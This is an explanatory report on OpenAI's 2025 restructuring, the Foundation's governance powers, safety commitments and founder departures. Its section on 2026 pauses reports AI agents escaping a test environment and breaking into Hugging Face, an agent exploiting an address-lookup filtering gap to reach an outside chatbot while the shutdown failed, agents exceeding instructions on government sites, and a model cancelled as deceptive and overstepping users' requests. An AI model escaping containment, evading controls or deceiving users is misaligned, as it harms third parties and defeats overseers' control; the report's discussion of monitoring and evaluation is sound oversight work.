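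The Foundation's control comes from special shares, called Class N, that give it the sole right to appoint the company's directors, and does not depend on its 26 percent financial stake. Bracy (2026) observed in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell that whole stake and still control the board.

But the Foundation shares the power to remove directors. Shareholders can also dismiss a director by a two-thirds vote, although shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that these other shareholders could use the vote to remove directors they think care too much about the mission.

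That would be difficult at present. If each ordinary share carries one vote, shareholders other than the Foundation have 74 percent of the votes. The Foundation's opponents need 66.7 percent, so the owners of about nine in ten of those shares would have to agree. Microsoft could prevent this by siding with the Foundation. The company's board had seven members at closing, so shareholders could dismiss at most two in a year, and the Foundation would choose the replacements.

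The protection weakens if the Foundation's stake shrinks. If the Foundation sold all its ordinary shares, as Bracy says it could, it would still appoint every director but would have no block of votes to defend them. This may soon matter, because OpenAI has confidentially filed for a stock market listing (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*). Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's powers will survive the listing.

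A more immediate weakness is that the two boards have mostly the same members. At closing, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board, so they were in effect appointing themselves. Not For Private Gain argues that if most of them were loyal to the company first, the Foundation's power over appointments would do nothing for the mission and would mainly protect the directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft. The group notes a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a takeover by Musk. This gives OpenAI's leaders a reason to want the Foundation's control other than benefiting humanity, though it does not make that control a sham.

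OpenAI defends the overlap between the two boards as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". The attorneys general allowed most of it, but required at least two Foundation directors to have no seat on the company's board within a year. The first was Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the Safety and Security Committee. In July 2026 OpenAI appointed two new directors, but they sit on both boards, so neither counts towards the two. In September, Sizov (2026) reported for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, the Foundation's board gained Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who thinks there is a significant risk of losing control of AI. He would be the second if he stays off the company's board.

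### What the attorneys general obtained

OpenAI and California's attorney general signed a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) on 27 October, and Delaware's attorney general issued a statement with nearly the same conditions a day later. Most of the nonprofit's remaining authority over the business depends on these agreements. The California agreement has no expiry date, and neither side can end it without the other's written consent, so a later OpenAI board cannot withdraw on its own.

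Under the most important condition, OpenAI's certificate must make an exception to the balancing that the law normally requires of a PBC's directors. On "safety and security issues", the directors may consider only the mission. For example, if a new model had an unresolved flaw that could help someone build a weapon, and a rival was about to launch a similar product, the directors could not count the sales they would lose by waiting. The usual balancing would still apply to other decisions, such as how to price a subscription.

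This rule has two limits. First, its reach depends largely on what counts as a safety and security issue, and OpenAI has not published its interpretation. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering lobbying, where OpenAI's profits could easily conflict with the mission. Second, the mission is broad. A director who believes that humanity is better off with OpenAI ahead of less careful rivals can treat a quick launch as good for the mission. The rule would stop her from citing revenue, but she could still decide to launch quickly.

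The Safety and Security Committee has the strongest practical powers. It belongs to the Foundation, and its chair may not be a director of the company. He may, however, attend all the company's board meetings, and he receives the same information as its directors. The committee oversees safety practices in the development and release of models. It can require extra precautions or halt a release, even when a model falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The company also had to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security.

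The committee already had much of this authority. Its powers come from a September 2024 board resolution, and the new approval right only had to be "consistent with current practice". The attorneys general stopped OpenAI from weakening the committee or moving it to the company, which the December plan would have freed from nonprofit control. OpenAI has not published the resolution or the contract, so outsiders cannot judge exactly how much the attorneys general preserved.

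Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", since there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter has since provided a little such evidence, testifying in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model.

Other conditions protect the structure from later changes. Under the California agreement, the company needs the Foundation's written approval to:

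- change the mission in its certificate
- sell material assets
- create new shares that carry votes for directors, with an exception for some shares issued in acquisitions
- change its certificate or bylaws in ways that particularly harm the holder of the Class N shares

The Foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change of mission or a loss of its rights over appointments. He can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to examine the proposal. The notice gives him time to object but no automatic veto.

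The Foundation could also give up its control, which lasts "so long as" it holds the Class N shares. Its own board can decide to give them up. The directors would have to believe that doing so served the mission, and the attorney general would presumably get his 21 days to prepare a challenge. Still, a board made up mostly of the company's directors could one day propose again to end nonprofit control.

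### Why the Charter's absence from the certificate matters

The attorneys general also wanted the company to keep the Charter, including its stop-and-assist clause. An attorney in Jennings's office called this "one of the key concessions that we got". The Delaware Department of Justice describes the concession as a commitment by the PBC to use the Charter's principles to carry out the mission. The California text only requires the company to publish the Charter.

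Both versions leave the Charter outside the company's certificate of incorporation. Not For Private Gain treats the company as having adopted the Charter, but concedes that the stop-and-assist clause would bind the company legally only if it were in the certificate. The mission is in the certificate, so changing it requires the Foundation's written approval and 21 days' notice to California. The California agreement does not list changes to the Charter among the acts that require such approval or notice.

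The Charter's absence from the certificate would matter most if OpenAI's directors had to decide whether to stop competing with a careful rival, say one a year from AGI, and help it instead. If this is a safety and security issue, they may consider only the mission, and the Charter would be good evidence of what the mission requires. If it is business strategy, they must also weigh the interests of shareholders, who might lose hundreds of billions of dollars. The Charter puts the clause about helping a rival under the heading "long-term safety", which supports treating the decision as a safety issue. If the Charter were in the certificate, the directors would not need to settle which kind of issue it was.

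The clause had more force against investors under the capped-profit structure, because they had all signed agreements to put the Charter ahead of their returns. Investors now hold what OpenAI calls "traditional stock". The Charter has gained the support of two attorneys general, which may turn out to matter more than those agreements.

### Eight commitments compared

Not For Private Gain compares the old structure, the December plan and the final result on eight features. The table below uses the same list, and its last column rates each feature of the present structure against the capped-profit company. Some of these ratings are open to dispute.

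| Commitment | Capped-profit company (2019–2025) | December 2024 plan | PBC (since October 2025) | Change since 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission over profit | Yes | No | Only for safety and security decisions | Weakened |
| Nonprofit control | Direct control of the business | None | Appoints directors and can veto safety and security decisions | Weakened |
| State oversight | Of the nonprofit and, through it, the whole business | Almost none over the business | Of the nonprofit's remaining powers and the agreed conditions | Weakened in scope, strengthened in detail |
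| Independent board | Majority independent | No requirement | Majority independent | Kept |
| Nonprofit governance of AGI | Yes | No | No, apart from the powers above | Lost |
| The Charter | Ahead of investors' returns, by contract | No commitment | Published, but not in the certificate | Weakened |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2 percent, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly worth about $30 billion | 26 percent, plus a warrant for more shares | Strengthened or weakened, depending on OpenAI's future value |
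| Philanthropy | Little | Health care, education and science | $25 billion commitment | Strengthened |

Not For Private Gain counts the Charter as kept, but "weakened" seems more accurate, given what investors used to sign. The independent majority is also less secure than it looks, because the company's board decides which of its own members are independent. This matters because Not For Private Gain found that both directors appointed in July 2026 run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

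State oversight is the hardest feature to rate. The attorneys general used to supervise a charity that owed the public a duty in everything its business did. That duty now covers much less, but they rarely used their broader power publicly before 2024. They now have specific conditions to enforce, and OpenAI's leaders must meet regularly with California's attorney general, so the narrower arrangement may well lead to more supervision in practice.

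OpenAI's clearest break with what Altman told the Senate is that a nonprofit no longer governs AGI. Under the old arrangement, Microsoft's rights excluded AGI, so OpenAI could have decided not to sell it. Not For Private Gain calls this "a poignant loss" but accepts that the commitment would have been hard to reconcile with a stock market listing. The Foundation could still block the release of an AGI system that it considered unsafe. But if the system were safe and the only question was who should benefit from it, a board that must also consider shareholders would decide.

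The nonprofit's philanthropy has grown from almost nothing. It began 2025 with about $14 million and gave away some $41 million that year, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) announced an initial commitment of $25 billion for curing diseases and for technical defences against the risks of AI, but gave no date by which the Foundation would spend it. The money could do a great deal of good, but it is a weak substitute for control because the founders set out to influence how people develop AI rather than to fund a medical charity.

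The choice of these eight features affects the impression the table gives. Campaigners who opposed the restructuring drew up the list, which is mostly restraints on the company. OpenAI might have added its ability to pay for frontier research or the number of people who use its products, and both would count as strengthened. The list also takes 2019 as its starting point, so it leaves out the earlier loss of the 2015 structure, under which no investor could profit from OpenAI.

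### What the profit caps were worth

Whether the nonprofit gained or lost financially depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Let V be the company's eventual value and C the most that investors and employees could have taken under the caps. The nonprofit would once have received everything above C, which is V − C, or nothing if V was smaller than C. It now owns 26 percent, or 0.26V. The two are equal when

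V − C = 0.26V, so V = C / 0.74.

If C were $1 trillion, the break-even value would be about $1.35 trillion, and the nonprofit would have about $350 billion under either structure. At OpenAI's value at closing, about $500 billion, the old claim would have yielded nothing, and the new stake is worth $130 billion. At $5 trillion, the old claim would have yielded $4 trillion, and the new stake yields $1.3 trillion. The nonprofit has therefore given up most of what it would have gained from extraordinary success in exchange for more money if OpenAI is only moderately successful. OpenAI created the caps for the extraordinary case. In 2019 it said that if it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and employees.

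The $1 trillion figure is an illustration, because OpenAI has not fully disclosed the caps. The earliest investors could reportedly receive about $100 billion in total, but later investors had claims too. If all the claims totaled less than $370 billion, the break-even value was below $500 billion, and the nonprofit was worse off on the day the deal closed.

The formula also assumes that V is known. The more uncertain V is, the more the nonprofit gave up. Suppose that C is $1 trillion and OpenAI is equally likely to end up worth $200 billion or $1.8 trillion. Its average value is $1 trillion, and at that value the old claim would pay nothing. But the claim would pay $800 billion half the time, so it is worth $400 billion on average, compared with $260 billion for the 26 percent stake.

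This simplified calculation omits the nonprofit's small direct holding under the old structure. It also omits the warrant, a right to receive more shares later, which could return some of the extraordinary gains to the Foundation. The calculation assumes that the Foundation keeps its full 26 percent. If new share issues reduced that to 20 percent, the break-even value would fall to $1.25 trillion.

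The warrant pays out if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and the further the price is above that level, the more shares the Foundation gets. The price would reach that level by growing about 16.6 percent a year. If OpenAI issued no new shares, a tenfold rise would make the company worth about $5 trillion. Under the old structure, the nonprofit would have been entitled to 80 percent of that value in the example with $1 trillion of capped claims. To match that, the warrant would have to triple the Foundation's present stake, and OpenAI has not said how many shares it covers. In its tax filing for 2025, the Foundation valued its rights to further shares, apparently the warrant, at $26.8 billion, on top of $140.2 billion in equity.

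The trigger rewards the Foundation for very rapid growth and pays nothing extra if the share price rises only ninefold. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the Safety and Security Committee towards speed when caution would serve the public better. The effect on a single release is probably small, because the payment depends on the share price 15 years later, which a two-month delay would hardly change. The incentive is stronger for decisions that could permanently limit OpenAI's size, such as whether to stop competing with a safer rival.

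In safety decisions, the directors must not consider the financial interests of stockholders, and the Foundation is now one of the largest stockholders. Strictly applied, the rule would require them to ignore the Foundation's warrant. But a director could argue that a richer Foundation can do more for humanity, so she is thinking only of the mission when she takes the warrant into account.

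## Do OpenAI's commitments still change what it does?

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI twice stopped training its most capable models, and it also delayed one release and cancelled another. These decisions slowed its work and probably lost it money, so they are better evidence about its promises than anything it wrote during the restructuring. OpenAI has a worse record on some of its older promises.

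### Two pauses and a cancelled model

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says it responded by pausing reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks.

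OpenAI also slowed the release of its next model, GPT-6 Astra, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level of risk in its own safety framework. Anthropic, its closest rival, said that month that its best models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards it had set out. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this a reversal of the two companies' usual roles. The delay was brief. Fortune (2026) reported that by early September OpenAI was releasing GPT-6 Astra with a "critical" rating for cybersecurity, the first it had given. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical. The framework's age is a fair reason to revise it, but a risk threshold does little to restrain a company that changes the threshold as soon as a model reaches it.

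The second pause came in late September. An agent in training was trying to find out who wrote an article. When ordinary searches failed, it exploited a gap in the filtering of internet address lookups to question a public chatbot outside its test environment. According to The Beijing News (2026), a new alarm went off within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and staff took two and a half hours to stop the run. OpenAI then halted training and testing of its latest models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes the company's promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI later said that the pause came "at a real competitive cost", but gave no figure.

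On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026) says the model was due in ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and went beyond what users had asked without checking back. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so the cancellation probably left it without a better product to sell for a few weeks.

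Those weeks may have cost OpenAI revenue. *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, no higher than two months earlier, and that its results for the quarter were nearly 20 percent below its own projections. Competition could explain the shortfall as well as caution does. Altman had also said in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because so much safety work remained, so investors who wanted to sell would have to wait longer.

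A company that had stopped caring about its mission might still have done much of this, because OpenAI was under investigation after July and a model that deceives its users is a bad product. Suppose that a company still bound by its promises would cancel such a model nine times out of ten, and an unbound one that feared lawsuits and angry customers would do so six times out of ten. Someone who thought it 50 percent likely that OpenAI was still bound should then raise that estimate to only 60 percent after the cancellation. The September pause may be somewhat stronger evidence, because the agent that caused it had done little harm. But OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing that other agents had exceeded their instructions on federal government websites, so it was under outside pressure then too.

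OpenAI's managers appear to have made all of these decisions. Altman and Jain explained them in public, and OpenAI has not credited the Safety and Security Committee, through which the Foundation can halt a release. The attorneys general preserved that power so that someone other than the managers could stop a release. The events of 2026 are therefore evidence of what OpenAI's present leaders will do under pressure, but much weaker evidence of whether the Foundation would restrain leaders who cared less about safety.

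### Outside assessors with limited access

Altman pledged on 12 September to let independent evaluators work inside OpenAI with the same access as employees, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, explained in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this access matters because outsiders had usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

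In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the first four assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. METR, another testing organisation, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out a six-week on-site review of OpenAI's own tests for deception and manipulation. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

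The assessors will see material that outsiders rarely see, including unfinished models, training data and monitoring records, but their access will be limited. OpenAI agrees the scope of each assessment and may ask them to leave confidential evidence out of a report, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

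Altman pledged employee-level access, but about nine weeks later OpenAI was offering a programme of short, negotiated projects. Safety researchers told NPR that the programme falls far short of what OpenAI had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that it does not meet Altman's pledge, but welcomes it because the assessors are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to admit them. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord, and did not mention the pledge.

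Still, CSET expects this kind of commitment to become burdensome over time. So far, OpenAI has devoted some staff time and computing power to it. The larger burden will come if an assessor publishes an embarrassing finding and OpenAI then has to decide whether to invite the assessors back.

### The proposal to limit superintelligence

On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far superintelligence (AI much more capable than people) may exceed human abilities. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. Under their plan, a developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

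They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the actual words of a passage the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, its perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n). A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in ten would score 10, and a better model would score lower. OpenAI has published its models' scores, so outsiders have something to check. But reinforcement learning trains a model to complete tasks, and it could make an agent much more capable without improving its predictions of text. The agent that got out in September was trained this way.

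Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. It therefore does not restrict OpenAI yet, although Altman and Brockman would find it embarrassing to back down. It does show that they still believe in setting limits. In 2023 they and Sutskever had already called for the public to set the limits of superintelligence democratically, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*.

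### The missing computing power and the dissolved teams

In July 2023 OpenAI made its most specific promise of resources for safety. It set up a team called Superalignment, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves, and said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that Superalignment never got close to that share and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more compute. OpenAI dissolved the team the same month, after Sutskever and Leike had resigned.

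The promise was smaller than it sounds, because "secured to date" covered only the computing power OpenAI had or had arranged by July 2023. If OpenAI's total tripled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be less than 1 percent of the total by the start of the fourth year. Growth therefore made the promise easier to keep, which makes a shortfall harder to excuse.

Leike wrote as he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Axios, *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, 2024). Altman and Brockman replied that there was "no proven playbook" for reaching AGI. Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* found their statement vague and took it to mean that OpenAI would learn about safety while developing real products. OpenAI also said it was spreading the team's work across its other research groups. If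 so, the team's budget understates what OpenAI spent on alignment, and OpenAI could resolve the question by publishing the total. The four-year period ends in July 2027.

OpenAI now devotes substantial computing power to a different kind of safety. According to SmarterX's *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training*, OpenAI's expanded monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the models it monitors. Monitoring can catch an agent that misbehaves, but the Superalignment team was meant to find out how to build systems that would not misbehave.

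The *OpenAI Report Card*, which campaigners published to mark the first anniversary of the attorneys general agreements, accuses OpenAI of dissolving four safety teams since the restructuring. But OpenAI closed two of them a year or more before the restructuring: Superalignment in May 2024, and AGI Readiness, which studied how prepared OpenAI and the world were for AGI, in October 2024. TechCrunch reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had closed the third, Mission Alignment, which explained the company's mission to staff and the public. OpenAI called this a routine reorganisation. The campaigners rely on a careers blog for their claim about the fourth team, Preparedness, which worked on catastrophic risks, so that claim needs better evidence.

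A team's work can continue after the team is closed, and OpenAI still had safety staff who could stop GPT-6.1 Astra. But a named team with a promised budget lets outsiders check whether the company has kept its word, and that has become harder at OpenAI. Critics also blame poor safeguards for the Hugging Face break-in, in which the agents escaped and coordinated their attack undetected. In September 2026, the California attorney general's office announced an investigation of the break-in.

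### The Foundation's first year

The Foundation's board has grown from eight members to eleven. Nine of the eleven also sit on the company's board, so the overlap has fallen only from 88 to 82 percent. Paul Christiano, appointed on 9 September 2026, joined Zico Kolter as the second director who is not on the company's board, seven weeks before the attorneys general's deadline. The *Report Card* treats the appointment as public relations during an uproar about safety. The timing fits that reading, but OpenAI could have met the requirement with someone far less worried about AI. Christiano can ask awkward questions and see confidential answers, even though he and Kolter have only two of the eleven votes.

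The committee is still known to have used its power over releases only twice, in the requests for delay that Kolter described in court in May. No public evidence shows it halting a release against the managers' wishes. It may never have needed to, since managers who expect a refusal have a reason to delay a model themselves. Outsiders can't tell whether this is happening or the committee simply has no influence. OpenAI could make this clearer by disclosing, after each major release, whether the committee had asked for changes.

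The campaigners have stronger evidence about directors' outside interests, mainly from court documents in *Musk v. Altman* and press reports. About two months after the agreements, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, personally hold shares. Altman also has a stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion Energy, a fusion company that has been negotiating to sell electricity to OpenAI. In total, he holds more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, also runs Sierra, one of OpenAI's business partners.

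These deals may have been good for OpenAI, and they would be less troubling if the directors with a stake in them had recused themselves. The *Report Card* does not establish whether they did. But OpenAI promised in its Charter to minimise conflicts of interest that could compromise broad benefit, and interests on this scale seem hard to reconcile with that promise. A US House committee has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked for scrutiny of Altman's dealings before any stock market listing.

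At the end of 2025 the Foundation held about $167 billion in OpenAI shares and rights to shares. It gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations that year, an average of roughly $200,000 each. The nonprofit had little to give away until the recapitalization, nine weeks before the end of the year. Its 2025 giving is therefore not a fair guide to how quickly it will spend the $25 billion it has pledged, which would take some 600 years at that rate.

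The OpenAI Foundation's giving in 2026 would be a better test, but the total will probably become public only with its next tax return, in late 2027. The foundation lists three programmes: life sciences, protection against AI's risks, and support for civil society. In August and September it announced work on public health data, forecasts for small farmers and voice technology, and it was still recruiting staff.

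Meeting the pledge could also slightly weaken the Foundation's control over OpenAI, because nearly all its wealth is OpenAI stock. To raise $25 billion at the stock's value at the end of 2025, it would have to sell about 18 percent of its shares. Its stake in the company would fall from 26 to about 21 percent, leaving it fewer votes to protect the directors it appoints.

### Would the stop-and-assist clause apply now?

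Keeping the stop-and-assist clause would require OpenAI to give up more than keeping any of its other promises. The Charter's example of a trigger is a value-aligned, safety-conscious rival with a better-than-even chance of success within two years. By late 2026, that possibility no longer seemed remote.

Anthropic is the obvious candidate for the "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" described in OpenAI's Charter. Outsiders can judge fairly well whether a project is safety-conscious from its testing, disclosures and conduct under pressure. Anthropic offered access to outside evaluators before OpenAI did, although it saw no need to pause in August when OpenAI did. Altman would struggle to deny that Anthropic is safety-conscious, since he publicly endorsed a September essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress. Whether a project is value-aligned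 is much harder to judge, because the Charter does not say whose values count.

Anthropic appears to be slightly ahead of OpenAI, based on rankings. In November the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. But such rankings cover only publicly available models, and both companies have stronger ones that they have not released. Outsiders therefore can't tell which company is really ahead, and each company knows only how strong its own unreleased models are.

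Developers can only forecast how close they are to AGI. In June, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that they expected AI systems to do "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028. By September, according to Fortune, OpenAI's agents were producing more than three days' worth of research for every day its human researchers worked. If that measure is sound, the forecast came true about 18 months early. In November, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg provisionally estimated a 65 percent chance that what he calls "minimal AGI" would arrive before 2028.

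Whether such forecasts meet the trigger depends on what "success" means. If it means building AGI before OpenAI, a 65 percent chance that somebody will build AGI within two years is not enough. Anthropic would also need at least a 77 percent chance of being first, since 0.65 × 0.77 is about 0.5, and a narrow lead in a public ranking does not justify that much confidence. If "success" only means building AGI within two years, whether or not OpenAI also does, Anthropic may already qualify. But a company a few weeks behind would have nearly the same chance, so OpenAI might have to stop competing while it was almost level. The first reading fits the words "before we do" better, but it also means that in a close race the clause might not apply until there was little time left to help anyone.

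OpenAI's leaders now seem to prefer a coordinated slowdown to the stop-and-assist clause as a way to avoid a dangerous race. The June plan has OpenAI building an automated AI researcher and giving everyone on Earth "a personal AGI", although Brockman, in remarks that Not For Private Gain quoted, had denied that building AGI was the goal. The plan also proposes an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown. By July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition on the same premise, that competitive pressure prevents any one company from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports Altman saying that OpenAI helped to shape the petition's language. OpenAI's own pauses show that a company can slow down alone for at least a few weeks, but the stop-and-assist clause would require it to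 do so permanently.

OpenAI could also argue against the clause by citing the Charter's promise to avoid unduly concentrating power, since the leading project would have fewer serious rivals if the second-placed developer joined it. Altman and Brockman's November statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, says that competition helps prevent such concentration. This objection has some force, but OpenAI's founders knew that helping a rival would leave fewer competitors. They promised to help anyway because they were more afraid of a late race without time for precautions.

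The Charter appoints nobody to decide whether the conditions are met. The expert panel that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on in 2025 would have checked only OpenAI's claims to have reached AGI, and their contract no longer appears to depend on the panel. OpenAI has not publicly asked the Safety and Security Committee to watch for a rival that qualifies for help. That leaves the company's directors and executives to invoke the clause, and many of them would lose a great deal of money by doing so.

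## What happened when founders and leaders left OpenAI?

Eight of OpenAI's eleven founders have left. In December 2026 only Sam Altman and Greg Brockman still worked at the company, and a third founder, Wojciech Zaremba, had moved to its nonprofit. Several of the largest changes to the founding commitments began before the departures that people blame for them. Departures could still explain why some of those commitments weakened, if the people who left were the ones who cared most about them.

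### The eleven founders

In its 2015 announcement, OpenAI named nine founding members, with Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs.

| Founder | Left OpenAI | Reason given at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Pamela Vagata | 2016 | None known |
| Trevor Blackwell | 2017 | None known |
| Vicki Cheung | 2017 | None known |
| Elon Musk | February 2018 | A possible conflict of interest with Tesla's work on AI |
| Durk Kingma | 2018 | None known |
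| Andrej Karpathy | 2017, and again in February 2024 | A job at Tesla; the second time, he said no particular event had prompted him |
| Ilya Sutskever | May 2024 | A new project that mattered to him personally |
| John Schulman | August 2024 | To concentrate on alignment research at Anthropic |
| Wojciech Zaremba | Has not left | Works at the OpenAI Foundation |
| Greg Brockman | Has not left | Took a sabbatical in 2024 |
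| Sam Altman | Has not left | Lost his job for five days in November 2023 |

Five of OpenAI's eleven founders had left by the time it published its Charter in April 2018, although Karpathy later returned for a year. In July 2024, *Only 4 of OpenAI’s 11 Founders Are Still With the Company* (2024) counted four remaining, and Schulman's departure the next month left three. Zaremba left frontier research in March 2026 to run the Foundation's programme on "AI resilience", which he discussed with Heath in *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out* (2026).

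The reasons people gave when they left OpenAI are not very reliable. Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Much of what we know about the private views of people who left comes from testimony in *Musk v. Altman* two or more years later. The testimony was under oath, but lawyers chose the questions, and some of the witnesses now run competing companies.

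### Musk in 2018 and the Anthropic group in 2020

In February 2018, OpenAI said Musk was leaving its board to avoid a future conflict of interest, because Tesla was doing more AI work. At the trial, Altman said Musk had left because he had lost faith in OpenAI, and that Musk had written it would never be a "serious counterweight" to DeepMind (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Musk later said that Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charity he had paid for.

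OpenAI set up its capped-profit company thirteen months after Musk left. The main cause was the cost of computing power, which had already led the founders to discuss a for-profit company before he left. His departure probably hastened the change, since he also withdrew financial support. Sutskever told the court, "If there is no funding, there is no big computer," as reported in Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. Microsoft eventually supplied $13 billion.

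The nonprofit would not necessarily have been safer if Musk had stayed, since he had wanted control of OpenAI himself. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Altman recalled at the trial that the other founders had asked Musk what would happen to his control when he died. By Altman's account, Musk answered that perhaps it "should pass to my children". Inheritance would have extended the founder's control beyond his death without ensuring that his heirs shared his aims.

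The next large wave of departures began in December 2020, when Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, resigned. OpenAI said that he and a handful of colleagues were planning a project that would probably involve less product development and more research. The project became Anthropic, which seven former OpenAI leaders founded in 2021. Amodei has since denied that they left over OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft. He says that it is unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision and better to pursue your own.

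OpenAI had become more commercial before this group left. It started selling access to its models in June 2020 and gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to one of them, GPT-3, that September. The new emphasis on products was probably one reason the group left, given how OpenAI described their plans. No later change to OpenAI's legal structure or Charter can be clearly traced to their absence. They might have argued for a slower release of ChatGPT in 2022, but that is a guess. Their absence had a more visible effect in November 2023, when OpenAI's board needed someone to run the company without Altman. The board approached Amodei about a possible merger with Anthropic, and he declined.

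### How the board removed Altman and took him back

In November 2023 the nonprofit's board had six members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at OpenAI, and Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner were independent directors. Under the bylaws, a majority could remove any director without warning or a formal meeting. Three other directors had resigned earlier that year, which reduced the number of votes needed to dismiss Altman from five to four.

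On Friday 17 November Sutskever and the three independent directors used this power to dismiss Altman as chief executive, remove him from the board and remove Brockman as its chair. In a statement published by OpenAI (2023), they said that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it harder for them to do their job, but they gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The directors expected Brockman to stay as an employee, but he resigned within hours, as Fortune (2023) reported.

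Microsoft, the largest investor, had received no warning. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, later testified that he could not get clear answers from the directors about their reasons, and he called the whole thing "amateur city". Over the weekend Murati and other executives tried to bring Altman back. On Sunday the board instead replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video site Twitch. Nadella then offered Altman and Brockman jobs leading a new AI research team at Microsoft. He said in court that he wanted to stop them from starting a company or joining Google or Musk's xAI.

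On Monday OpenAI's employees sent the board a letter saying they might resign and follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft unless all the directors resigned and the two men returned. Microsoft had assured the employees that it had jobs for all of them. More than 500 people had signed when InformationWeek published *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*. The number later rose to 745 of about 770 employees, or 97 percent.

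One signatory was Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier. Staff had put growing pressure on him all weekend, according to people familiar with events who spoke to The Irish Times (*OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*, 2023). He apologised publicly for his part in the dismissal and testified in 2026 that he had signed to keep the company from being destroyed.

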